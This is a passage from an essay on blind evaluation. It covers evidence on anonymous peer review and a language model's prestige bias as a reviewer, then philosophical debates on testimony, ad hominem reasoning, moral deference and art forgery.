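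Between 2015 and 2017, 25 of the Nature group's journals let authors choose whether to hide their names from reviewers, and only 12 per cent of submissions were anonymous. Authors from the least prestigious institutions chose anonymity 13 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for those from the most prestigious. The journals accepted 25 per cent of the anonymous papers and 44 per cent of the others, but this difference is weak evidence about the effect of anonymity, because different people chose each option.

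Anonymity may also open a field to newcomers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see authors' names. The comparison accounted for each conference's size, age and reputation, but conferences that want new contributors may be more likely to adopt anonymous review, which could explain some of the difference.

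### One conference, reviewed twice

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, give the most detailed account of how reviews change when reviewers can't see authors' names. They studied 530 proposals for talks at the 2018 meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, whose members include many of the psychologists and economists who study bias. Each proposal was a 600-word abstract. At least three reviewers rated it from 1 to 9 with the authors' names, and at least three others rated it without them.

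The conference had room for 108 talks. A programme based only on the ratings with names would have shared about 43 talks (40 per cent) with one based only on the ratings without names. Two programmes drawn by lot would have shared about 22.

Much of this disagreement was ordinary disagreement between reviewers rather than an effect of hiding names. At Uchida's conference, two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only about 0.25, whether or not they saw names. If Pleskac's reviewers agreed about as much, the average of three reviewers would correlate with the average of another three at (3 × 0.25)/(1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5. Two such panels would share about 44 per cent of their top 108, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. By this rough estimate, replacing one anonymous panel with another would change the programme nearly as much as hiding the names did.

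Pleskac called this noise the team's "biggest surprise", according to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). He suggested that conferences might pick a group of strong submissions and then draw lots among them. By using a lottery, conferences would at least admit how little the final ranking means, and a famous name would give no advantage within that group.

Some biases shrank when authors' names were hidden, but others appeared or grew. The table uses estimates from the supplement to the study, *Single- vs. double-blind review*. Each figure is the difference in rating, in standard deviations, associated with one characteristic when the others stay the same. Bold marks estimates whose 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

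| Characteristic | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| More senior authors (one standard deviation) | **+0.15** | +0.06 |
| First author a PhD student, not a full professor | **+0.62** | +0.05 |
| First author a research scientist, not a full professor | **+0.67** | +0.06 |
| First author Asian, not White | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| First author at a more prestigious institution (one standard deviation) | **+0.17** | +0.12 |
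| First author male, not female | +0.18 | **+0.38** |
| More male authors (one standard deviation) | −0.05 | **−0.15** |

The results for seniority fit the usual argument for anonymity. Reviewers rated submissions with senior authors more highly when they could see the authors' names, and this advantage largely disappeared when they couldn't. They also favoured PhD students over full professors as first authors, but only when they could see the names, so a student with a senior supervisor apparently did best.

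The result for Asian authors is fragile. Neither estimate differs clearly from zero, and the evidence of bias is the gap between them, whose interval only just excludes zero. But the gap could matter in practice. Of the 108 submissions that reviewers rated highest with names visible, 19 had Asian first authors, compared with 29 of the top 108 without names.

It is puzzling that men had a larger advantage when names were hidden, because reviewers couldn't favour men without knowing which authors were men. They may have responded to some difference in topic or writing. Reviewers who saw the names may also have made a small allowance for women, as the Australian managers seem to have done with résumés. But the top 108 submissions included more women as first authors when names were hidden (39) than when they were visible (35). An analysis limited to submissions with several authors also found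 no clear change in the gap, so it would be unwise to conclude that anonymity hurts women.

The evidence for these patterns is also weaker under stricter tests. According to the supplement, the changes for gender, race and seniority would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. A statistical model in which hiding names changed none of these preferences predicted the ratings about as well as one in which it changed them. Pleskac and colleagues reasonably prefer to judge each effect by its size and uncertainty rather than by a pass-or-fail test. But a study of another conference of the same size might well find different biases.

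Uchida found the opposite pattern for students. At the neuroscience conference, reviewers who saw names scored students' papers about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than papers by more senior applicants. When names were hidden, this gap shrank by more than 60 per cent, and the advantage of applicants from the twenty highest-ranked institutions shrank by about 30 per cent. Reviewers may favour students in one academic community and mark them down in another, so the results from one conference are a poor guide to who will gain from anonymity elsewhere.

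Researchers tend to think anonymity is fair, whatever its effects. In a survey of the decision-making society, the 173 respondents rated anonymous review much fairer than review with names. Those who had done more reviewing saw a smaller difference.

### Do anonymous reviewers choose better papers?

These changes in who succeeds don't show that reviewers judge more accurately. To test that, researchers have followed submissions for years and compared the reviewers' scores with what became of the work.

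Pleskac and colleagues first looked at the 108 talks that the conference accepted. Eighteen academics and twelve students rated the talks, while assistants counted the audience and the questions. Reviewers' ratings predicted none of these outcomes, whether or not the reviewers had seen the names. The authors' characteristics didn't predict them either. If reviewers favoured senior authors because they expected better talks, that expectation had no evident basis.

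However, this test could easily have missed a real correlation. The conference had already rejected the low-rated proposals, so the accepted talks probably varied less in quality than the proposals as a whole. With only 108 talks, the researchers would have detected a modest true correlation of 0.15 less than a third of the time.

Publication offers a better test because it covers all 530 submissions. By March 2025, 276 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Ratings made with and without names predicted publication about equally well. The researchers would probably have noticed a large difference in accuracy with this many submissions, but could easily have missed a small one. They concluded that seeing the names didn't improve reviewers' judgment enough to justify the risk of favouritism.

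Uchida reached a similar conclusion using citations. She randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't, and checked five years later how the papers had done. Scores from the two groups predicted citations equally well. Selecting papers by anonymous scores alone would have nearly eliminated a gap of 12 percentage points between the acceptance rates of students and other applicants. For most acceptance rates, she could rule out a loss of more than five citations per paper, compared with an average of about 26.

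Citations and publications are imperfect measures of quality, because famous authors may get more of them for equally good work. On these measures, reviewers who favour famous authors may seem more accurate than they are. Reviewers who don't see authors' names but do equally well may therefore be better judges. Uchida makes this point, but neither her study nor Pleskac's has an unbiased measure of quality that could confirm it.

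She also investigated why reviewers treated students differently. In 2024 she asked reviewers at the same conference to predict whether each paper would be published, how often it would be cited, how engaging the talk would be, and how much the author and the conference would benefit. Much of the students' disadvantage came from reviewers' beliefs about things other than the paper's quality, especially the quality of the talk, and some came from underestimating the students' papers. Neither explained the advantage of highly ranked institutions, which suggests that reviewers simply preferred them.

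The finding about talks complicates the case for anonymity, because conference organisers may reasonably want engaging speakers, and hiding names makes it harder to choose them. But this conference had asked reviewers to judge significance, originality, clarity and relevance to the audience. Organisers could consider speaking ability separately, after anonymous reviewers have judged the research.

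One study suggests that anonymity can improve selection. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, 2022) discusses a leading computer science conference that switched to hiding authors' names. The switch had only a small effect on prestige bias, and reviewers disagreed more afterwards. Smirnova and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that anonymous review is better at separating influential papers from failures. Selection can improve even as disagreement rises, because a shared bias can make reviewers agree. But the evidence comes from comparing different years, so other changes at the conference could account for the improvement. Uchida's randomised experiment found no increase in disagreement and no clear gain in accuracy.

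### When the reviewer is a language model

Some reviewers now use large language models to help write their reports. These AI systems are trained on vast amounts of text and may have learned universities' reputations from it. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. They took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and replaced the real authors with invented ones from two elite and two less prestigious American universities. They then prompted the model to act as an editor or a reviewer and collected about 400,000 responses.

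The model recommended rejecting 6.7 per cent of papers without authors' names and 5.0 per cent with them. Listing a less prestigious university raised the rejection rate by half a percentage point but hardly changed the model's quality scores for the same papers. The increase was clearest in biology. The invented author's sex or race generally made too little difference to distinguish from chance.

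The half-point difference is tiny compared with the 43 points that separated Smith from Inoua among human reviewers, though Howell and colleagues call it a strong prestige bias. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since Howell used ten papers that a leading journal had already published and didn't mention any Nobel laureates. The huge number of responses also makes the results seem more precise than they are. Repeating a prompt thousands of times can reveal a small effect in how one model treats ten papers, but it provides little evidence about other papers or newer models.

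The estimate for hiding names altogether is less certain than the one for prestige, because only 500 of the responses came from prompts without an author. If those responses are independent, their rejection rate of 6.7 per cent has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the fall of 1.7 points could be partly due to chance.

Howell and colleagues also used the model to generate CVs for the same fictitious authors. The CVs of those at elite universities listed more publications and citations, and were far more likely to include a permanent post. In reality, permanent posts are more common at less research-intensive institutions. This makes it plausible that the model had learned to associate prestige with success, but doesn't prove that this association caused the rejections.

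Anonymity was difficult to achieve even in this artificial setting. With the names removed and no internet access, GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers, some of which had already attracted press coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the writers. A journal could ask authors to make similar changes before an AI system reviews their work, but it would have to check that the altered abstract still described the same paper.

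## Is who says it evidence of whether it is right?

Knowing who wrote something helps a reader judge whether it is right only to the extent that the reader has to take the writer's word for it. For example, a referee who can't rerun an experiment has to decide whether to believe the people who say they ran it, and knowing their names may help. Names aren't needed to judge a proof if the referee can check every line.

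### What the reader takes on trust

Suppose a woman in a shop tells another customer that it would be wrong to buy a certain farm's pork, and says nothing more. The customer has nothing to assess except the speaker. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Hills (2013) calls a moral claim without supporting reasons "pure moral testimony".

The speaker might instead argue that the farm keeps its pigs in crates too small to turn round in, that it is wrong to pay for such treatment when other food is available, and that other food is available, so it is wrong to buy the pork. This argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But a customer who has never seen the farm has to take the premise about the crates on trust, and a vet who inspected the farm last week is a better source for it than a rival farmer. The speaker's identity is therefore evidence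 about that premise, but not about whether the conclusion follows.

A customer who used to work at the farm and already accepts the moral premise is in a different position. For her this is a valid argument from known premises, and it is equally good from the vet, the rival or someone with a freezer full of the same pork. How much an author's name can add therefore depends on the reader as well as on the text. (The name may also settle what an ambiguous premise means, as Asch argued about Jefferson's "rebellion".)

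Fallacy Files, a website about bad reasoning, similarly distinguishes endorsements from arguments. On its account, a celebrity's endorsement loses much or all of its value as evidence once we know that someone paid for it, while an argument should be judged on its merits even if the arguer would gain from our accepting it. That is right when we know the premises, but too simple when we take them on trust, because the arguer is then giving testimony too.

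### Personal attacks and the origins of beliefs

Logic textbooks warn against two ways of judging a claim by its source. One is the *genetic fallacy*, which is accepting or rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about benzene, but chemists later found good evidence for the ring, so it would be a mistake to reject it because of the dream. If the dream had been the only evidence, it would have been fair to criticize the claim on those grounds, but this would only have removed the reason to believe in the ring, without showing that benzene had some other structure.

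An *ad hominem* argument, in the modern sense, answers a claim by attacking the person who made it. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, traces the phrase to the more respectable practice of arguing from what an opponent has already conceded, which John Locke described in 1689 as a familiar method. Textbooks began calling personal attacks *ad hominem*, and condemning them as fallacies, only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

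Hitchcock thinks people rarely make the mistake that the textbooks condemn. In 2005 Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist, claimed on a slide that almost all criticism of climate predictions had backing from people with much to lose if policies changed. Textbook writers would accuse him of arguing that the critics were therefore wrong. Hitchcock suggested to him that the point was to warn the audience to examine the critics' arguments closely, and Barker agreed. On this view, an allegation of bias is a fair reason to examine an argument more closely, but it doesn't prove the argument is bad.

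This is a sensible rule for judges, but it may be too generous as a description of what people do. Barker's first answer was that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth, and he later accepted an interpretation that Hitchcock offered him. Listeners can also draw the bad inference on their own. Someone who puts down a paper when they learn who paid for it has rejected an argument because of its source, and nobody else will see the reasoning. Blind evaluation guards against private mistakes of this kind, which wouldn't appear in Hitchcock's collection of letters and speeches.

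Hitchcock did find one author who reasoned openly from the person to the work. Adam Smith inferred from the letters of the philosopher Lord Shaftesbury that he had a weak constitution, and from this that he lacked the stamina for abstract thought. Hitchcock accepts this kind of argument in principle, since facts about an author can help us predict what is in the books. He rejects Smith's inference, however, and offers the physicist Stephen Hawking as a counterexample. Anyone who has Shaftesbury's books can also judge his capacity for abstract thought by reading them.

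Douglas Walton, who wrote extensively on fallacies, took a position between Hitchcock's and the textbooks'. In his *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem in Political Argumentation*, he divides personal attacks into reasonable, weak and fallacious ones, and holds that they properly target the arguer's credibility. According to Scientific American, he later held that most are fallacious, but that an attack on someone's character is legitimate when it bears on the point at issue. For example, a witness's record of lying is relevant to whether the jury should believe her account of a robbery, but not to whether her arithmetic is right, because the jury can check that.

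Psychologists who apply probability theory to everyday arguments reach a similar conclusion. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, proposed that many textbook fallacies are types of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. In *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), Hahn, Harris and Corner added the speaker's reliability as another factor. They call their approach Bayesian because it uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change the odds on a claim.

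Suppose an honest source would report a successful drug trial 80 per cent of the time if the drug works and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A report of success then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 8. If the source is honest only half the time and otherwise tosses a coin to decide what to report, the probability of a report of success is 65 per cent if the drug works and 30 per cent if it doesn't, so the report multiplies the odds by only about 2.2. With a poorer trial, for which the honest source's probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, replacing the honest source with the unreliable one lowers the multiplier only from 1.5 to 1.2.

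In this example the source matters most when the content is strong, because doubts about the source can reduce the value of weak evidence only slightly. No fixed discount for a speaker of doubtful reliability can therefore be right for every argument. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that people's judgments did combine content and source multiplicatively, as the researchers' approach predicts.

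### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Some people go further and claim that an argument, once fully understood, *screens off* its author's authority. One fact screens off another if knowing the first makes the second useless as evidence. For example, the month is a good guide to whether a pond has frozen, but it adds nothing if you already have the week's temperature readings.

Authority is supposed to be indirect evidence. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they know those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and a reader who has the arguments no longer needs the sign. A correct proof, for example, is still correct if a schoolchild wrote it. In symbols, P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument), which means that once the reader knows the argument, learning who the author is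 doesn't change the probability of the claim.

The equation holds only if the reader has understood the argument perfectly, and readers make mistakes. Suppose that 5 per cent of a careful mathematician's proofs contain a serious error, and 95 per cent of a crank's do. A referee spots the error in 80 per cent of faulty proofs and never objects to a sound one. If the referee finds nothing wrong, the chance that the proof is faulty is still about 1 per cent for the careful mathematician and 79 per cent for the crank. Even after reading both proofs with equal care, the referee would be foolish to ignore the names. A referee who missed only one faulty proof in a thousand would bring the crank's figure down to 2 per cent, so authority matters less as the reader becomes more competent.

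An expert is also more likely than an amateur to know about evidence on the other side. If a historian and a student give the same argument about a battle, the historian's version deserves slightly more belief, because she would probably have mentioned any document that contradicted it, while the student may never have heard of it.

### True statements from someone with an interest

An author can also leave out contrary evidence on purpose. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails. It lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time, so each head doubles the odds that it favours heads and each tail halves them. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads.

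The listener's conclusion should depend on how the speaker chose what to report. If the speaker would have reported those three tosses whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker was reporting every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. Yudkowsky also imagines a speaker who would mention those three tosses only if the chance of a heads bias exceeded 98 per cent. That would take at least eight heads in the ten tosses, so the same report would imply odds of at least 64 to 1 in favour of heads.

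A listener can know that every word of a report is true and still be badly wrong because they don't know enough about the speaker. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the speaker wants may be able to get all the relevant information from one party with a stake in the outcome. For instance, a buyer who knows that a car dealer wants a high price can treat every missing service record as a bad one, which gives the dealer a reason to produce all but the worst. A naive buyer doesn't notice what is missing. Competition between dealers won't generally protect such a buyer, though it can if the dealers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

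Under blind evaluation, a referee may not know that a drug's manufacturer wrote a paper, and so has less reason to ask about unpublished trials. A journal could deal with this by hiding authors' names but disclosing their financial interests to referees.

An argument for a conclusion can count against it if the listener knows that the speaker is partisan. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats each argument as a data point and supposes that the listener sees only a selection. A mediocre argument from a passer-by would be weak evidence for the conclusion. But if a paid advocate presents the same argument as the best available, the listener learns that there is probably nothing better.

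This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a reader can dismiss any unwelcome argument as selective. Yudkowsky answers that selection matters most to someone hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side. A reader who already knows the strongest arguments for her own view has no reason to suppose that her opponent is hiding more of them, so the facts he raises against her view still count.

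### When is a judge better off not knowing?

Knowing who produced a piece of work can help a judge who knows how well the name predicts quality, but it can mislead a judge who doesn't. A simple model shows how far off the judge's estimate of that has to be before blinding improves accuracy.

Two sources produce equal numbers of works. The true quality of the works averages +0.5 for one source and −0.5 for the other, with a variance of 1 within each source. A judge who reads a work gets an impression equal to its true quality plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. The measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the judge's estimate and the true quality.

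A judge who sees the source and knows both averages should estimate quality as halfway between her impression and the source's average, because quality and noise have equal variance. Her mean squared error is then (1 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.50.

A blind judge sees one pool of works with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. The best fixed number for her to multiply her impression by is 1.25/2.25, which gives an error of (1.25 × 1)/2.25 = 0.556.

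A third judge sees the source but believes that the averages are +d and −d. He also moves each estimate halfway towards the average he believes in, which puts it (d − 0.5)/2 away from where it should be. His error is 0.50 + 0.25(d − 0.5)².

| Judge | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Sees the source and knows the averages are ±0.5 | 0.500 |
| Sees the source and believes they are ±0.75 | 0.516 |
| Blind | 0.556 |
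| Sees the source and believes they are ±1 | 0.563 |
| Sees the source and believes they are ±1.5 | 0.750 |
| Sees the source and has the two averages the wrong way round | 0.750 |

Blinding produces less error once d exceeds about 0.97. Judges can therefore exaggerate the difference between the sources to nearly double its true size and still do slightly better with the names than without them. Many supporters of blinding would expect that limit to be lower. But even perfect knowledge of the sources reduces the error by only a tenth, while wildly wrong beliefs about them can increase it by much more.

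Screening off is a matter of degree. The less noise there is in the judge's reading of quality, the less it helps to know the averages. Knowing them reduces the error only from 0.093 to 0.091 when the noise variance is 0.1, but from 0.95 to 0.80 when it is 4. The point at which blinding does better stays between 0.95 and 0.99.

Reviewers at the conferences that Pleskac and Uchida studied predicted later success about equally well with and without names. Under the model, this could be because they responded to real differences between authors but exaggerated them about twofold, which cancelled out the benefit of knowing the names. Alternatively, the names may have carried almost no information and reviewers may have given them little weight, or the studies may have been too small to detect a difference of a few per cent.

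Equal treatment matters as well as accuracy. If two works are of exactly average quality, one from each source, the judge who knows the true averages will on average rate one at +0.25 and the other at −0.25. She is as accurate overall as anyone could be with her information, but she treats equally good works differently. An editor who wants equal treatment therefore has a reason to hide the source even from this judge.

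### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term *testimonial injustice* for the wrong done to a speaker when a hearer's prejudice leads them to give the speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. In Fricker's view, the jury wrongs him by convicting him and also wrongs him as a *knower*, a person who has knowledge to give.

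An innocent mistake about someone's reliability isn't testimonial injustice, which requires a prejudice that resists the evidence. The judge who believes the true averages therefore doesn't commit it, although a good author from the weaker source may still feel unfairly treated. The judge who believes the averages are ±1.5 does commit it if he believes this out of prejudice against the people in the weaker group and won't give the belief up.

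Blinding prevents this injustice when the judge can assess the work without the name. Fricker instead proposes that hearers notice their prejudice and raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility to compensate, which requires knowing who is speaking.

A case by Karen Jones, retold by Hills, shows how anonymity could hide useful evidence. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it except in flagrant cases. Some women tell him that certain men who want to join their group are sexist, and he can't see why. Jones thinks he should believe them anyway. If the complaints had reached him without names, he wouldn't have known that they came from women, who were probably better than he was at noticing sexism, and he would have had to rely on his own poor judgment.

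### Should anyone defer on moral questions?

Many philosophers find it odd to take a moral verdict on trust. Hills describes someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat, asks a friend, and simply accepts the answer. Few people would object to trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer. If trusting her moral verdict could also give someone knowledge, it is puzzling that doing so seems wrong.

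Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing knowledge from *moral understanding*. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and she can do the same in similar cases. These are abilities, and like riding a bicycle they come from practice rather than from being told. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because a friend said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills thinks his action therefore lacks moral worth.

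According to *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, this makes reliance on testimony less than ideal but not bad. It also doesn't follow that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. Hills concedes much of this in her survey. Someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't copy a temperate person who can. Likewise, someone with poor moral judgment may do better to follow good advice than to practise on difficult cases.

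Other critics deny that there is any special problem with moral testimony. Paulina Sliwa argues that the usual examples are misleading. In some, a person doesn't know that killing the innocent is wrong, and that ignorance is what disturbs us. Others involve a controversy such as meat-eating, and it is rash to trust anyone's bare assertion about a controversy, whether or not the subject is moral. In still others, the person asking seems to want to escape responsibility. Lewis (2020) replies that such explanations, even together, don't account for every troubling case. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, agrees that a moderate suspicion of moral testimony is justified but rejects the explanation from understanding and its main rivals.

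If Hills is right, there is a case for hiding who wrote a moral argument even when the author is trustworthy. A reader who sees an admired name may defer to it and never practise the abilities that make up understanding. But this applies only when the verdict comes with reasons, since an anonymous verdict without them gives the reader neither understanding nor a source to trust. Conversation may be better than either anonymity or deference. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when speaker and hearer work at it together.

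### Why a moral expert's record is hard to check

Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), raises a problem for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If such facts exist, deferring to someone who is good at finding them should be as sensible as deferring to a chemist about chemicals. Realists then have to explain why moral deference seems inappropriate. One explanation, proposed in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that in moral matters we usually seem to be deferring to an equal, which would look suspicious on any subject.

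To defer to someone with better moral judgment, we would have to know who that is. We can check a weather forecaster by comparing a year of forecasts with the rain that fell. Moral verdicts have no independent ground truth, so we can score them only against other moral judgments. If I use my own, the adviser with the best record will be the one who agrees with me most, and I will have little reason to defer when we disagree. If I use a panel's judgments, I need some way to check the panel.

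Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, might look for an adviser who is good at predicting consequences. A follower of Kant might want one who never treats a person merely as a means. The two could examine the same adviser's past verdicts and reach opposite conclusions about her expertise.

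Hills thinks the difficulty is smaller than it looks, because we only need someone with enough experience and good judgment to be right about the question we are asking, not about every moral question. She adds that moral disagreement should reduce our confidence in ourselves as much as in our advisers, so it can't by itself justify relying on our own opinion. McGrath's arguments support this, since they imply that people aren't entitled to rate their own judgment on controversial moral questions above that of those who disagree with them. Sherman (2014) disputes this in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*.

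We can partly check any adviser, human or AI, by seeing whether the adviser gets the facts right, has a stake in the answer, or changes the verdict when only an irrelevant detail changes. We can also test the adviser on cases where almost everyone agrees, though success on these easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. An adviser can pass all these checks and still be wrong, so they are better for exposing bad advisers than for identifying good ones.

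The judge in the model could use names safely because she knew how good each source was. Someone who hears a moral verdict without reasons depends entirely on the speaker and has no comparable way to find out how far to trust the speaker. He can still ask for the reasons and check them.

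## Is a work's origin part of its value?

A work's origin is part of its value when people are judging what somebody did, and not just the resulting object or text. The maker's name can then matter even to a judge who takes nothing on trust and can inspect all of the work. Philosophers have debated this mainly using forged paintings, because a forgery doesn't physically change when people learn who made it.

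### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren failed to win the critics' respect after the First World War. According to Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*, he planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for the critics to praise it, and then announce that he had painted it. He used badger-hair brushes so that no one would find a modern bristle in the paint, ground his own lapis lazuli, and found a way to make new paint crack like old paint. In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*. Abraham Bredius, an authority on Dutch painting, called it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". The forgery earned so much money that Van Meegeren kept quiet and painted more.

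One of Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers ended up with the Nazi leader Hermann Goering, and after the war the Dutch authorities arrested Van Meegeren as a collaborator. According to the New Statesman (2021), after six weeks in jail he said he had painted the picture himself, along with five other Vermeers and two De Hooghs. Nobody believed him, so investigators asked him to show his methods by painting another picture. In September 1945 a charge of forgery replaced the charge of collaboration. He received a one-year sentence and died in December 1947.

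Critics now find Van Meegeren's forgeries plainly worse than real Vermeers. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, mentions limp hands and light with no consistent source. Vermeer's name may have led Bredius to overlook such faults, or Van Meegeren's name may lead later critics to look for them. Without a blind comparison, we can't tell which.

### Lessing: a forgery is no uglier

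The philosopher Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that forgery is not an aesthetic fault. On his view, Han van Meegeren's confession that he had forged *Emmaus*, a supposed Vermeer, made the painting no less beautiful. The writer Arthur Koestler agreed, and thought that anyone who pays a fortune for an original they can't tell from a reproduction is confused or a snob. If Lessing and Koestler are right, a judge doesn't need to know who painted a picture to assess its beauty.

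Lessing thought forgeries lack originality. Irvin explains that Lessing meant the novelty of an artist's or school's whole output in its own time. Vermeer's style was new in the seventeenth century, but a painter who adopted it in the 1930s added nothing to the history of art. Lessing also objected to the gap between a forgery's style and its date, which he called a lack of artistic integrity.

This describes Van Meegeren well but doesn't explain what is wrong with forgery in general. Irvin points out that if Georges Braque had sold his own Cubist paintings as Picasso's, they would have been forgeries even though their style suited their date. Artists such as the duo Komar and Melamid, meanwhile, openly borrow earlier styles without forging anything. Dutton adds that Van Meegeren's pictures were original in one respect, since Vermeer never painted the heavy-lidded, sunken eyes that Van Meegeren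 gave his figures, but that kind of originality isn't worth much.

If Lessing's theory is right, a critic needs to know a picture's date to judge how original it was, but often doesn't need the painter's name. A blind evaluation could therefore often give the date and withhold the name.

### Goodman: knowing helps you learn to see

In *Arte y autenticidad*, Goodman imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hanging beside a copy so good that he can't tell them apart by looking. He knows from documents and X-rays which is the original. He argues that the pictures already differ aesthetically for him, because this knowledge is evidence of a difference he may learn to see. The knowledge also makes his looking a form of training and affects which details he compares now. This is true even if he never finds a difference.

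Goodman doubts that anyone could prove that nobody will ever see a difference between the two pictures, since nobody can test every kind of light and every future viewer. Even if such a proof were possible, he adds, a sceptic who used it to show that the pictures were aesthetically the same would be relying on something other than looking, which would undermine the sceptic's own principle that only looking counts.

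The encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* objects that Goodman confuses an aesthetic difference with an aesthetically relevant one. A better lamp also helps a viewer see a picture, but it isn't part of the picture. Goodman partly anticipated this objection. He noted that drunkenness and snow blindness also change how a picture looks, and he counted only differences in how people *ought* to look at it. He then needs a reason why people ought to look differently at an original and a copy, and the hope of training the eye doesn't show that the original is worth more. Goodman didn't claim that it is. He thought a copy by Rembrandt of a picture by Pieter Lastman might well be better than the original.

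His argument is more convincing as an explanation of how experts learn and how they go wrong. Each Van Meegeren they accepted as a Vermeer changed their idea of what a Vermeer looked like. Suppose real Vermeers score 0 for heaviness of the eyelids, and experts accept any picture within 3 points of one they have already accepted. They accept a forgery scoring 3, which lets them accept one scoring 6, and then one scoring 9. Dutton describes much the same drift in the actual forgeries. The later ones looked more and more like Van Meegeren's own work, and each seemed genuine because it resembled the ones before.

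Even amateurs could spot the forgeries once experts had grouped them separately, but the experts of 1937 had no such group for comparison. Irvin argues that an undetected forgery can therefore do wider harm, because people who learn from it will misjudge other works, including genuine ones.

These points don't count against blind evaluation as long as the judges eventually learn who made each work. A museum could ask trainees to assess a row of pictures without names, tell them who painted each one, and then have them look again. The trainees would make their first judgment without prejudice and still get the benefit that Goodman describes.

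### Dutton: a forgery misrepresents what someone achieved

Dutton thinks the origin of a work is part of what we appreciate. He imagines a man called Smith who is thrilled by the speed of a pianist's Liszt recording until a friend tells him that engineers sped up the tape. Smith hears the same sounds afterwards, but his enthusiasm vanishes. Koestler would call him a snob, but Dutton thinks his disappointment is reasonable, because Smith had believed he was admiring how fast the pianist could play.

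Dutton argues that every work of art is a performance, even a painting that has hung in a museum for generations. Fifteenth-century Italian painters, for example, had to give the Madonna a red robe and a blue cloak. A viewer who doesn't know this may enjoy the colours, but won't notice that Filippino Lippi solved the problem of harmonising them by covering the robe completely with the cloak. Dutton thinks forgery is wrong because it involves "misrepresentation of achievement". Van Meegeren's real achievement was to imitate a seventeenth-century style convincingly in the twentieth century. Dutton considers this far from negligible, but different in kind from Vermeer's achievement.

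The artist's name matters less in this theory than one might expect. Dutton says that some decent stanzas by Keats would need no radical reappraisal if they turned out to be Shelley's. But a musician who announces an improvisation but plays a piece prepared at home is misrepresenting an achievement, even if the music is entirely the musician's own.

Irvin doubts that achievement should count for so much. She imagines a painter with failing eyesight who works through a small magnifying glass and has to remember the details of the rest of the canvas. Critics notice that the style of one passage doesn't match another. When they learn about the painter's eyesight, they may blame her less and admire her more, but the mismatch is still a flaw in the painting. This is a good objection to judging a painting only by how difficult it was to make. Dutton could accept it, since he also rejects critics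 who care about origins at the expense of how the work looks.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff went further than Dutton and denied that critics can compare forgeries with originals at all. He thought "skilful" means something different for a Vermeer and for a forgery, just as it does for a portrait and a jailbreak. But Irvin notes that people sensibly compare Matisse's use of colour with Rembrandt's, although they painted in different periods. She suggests that a copy can even serve as a control, helping viewers find out which details of the original move them.

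Dutton's theory is compatible with much blind evaluation. An orchestra's screen hides who is playing, but the jury knows the playing is live. If the jury were hearing a recording, it would be judging the wrong thing. Organisers can often hide a person's identity while still telling judges how the person made the work.

### Why people prefer originals

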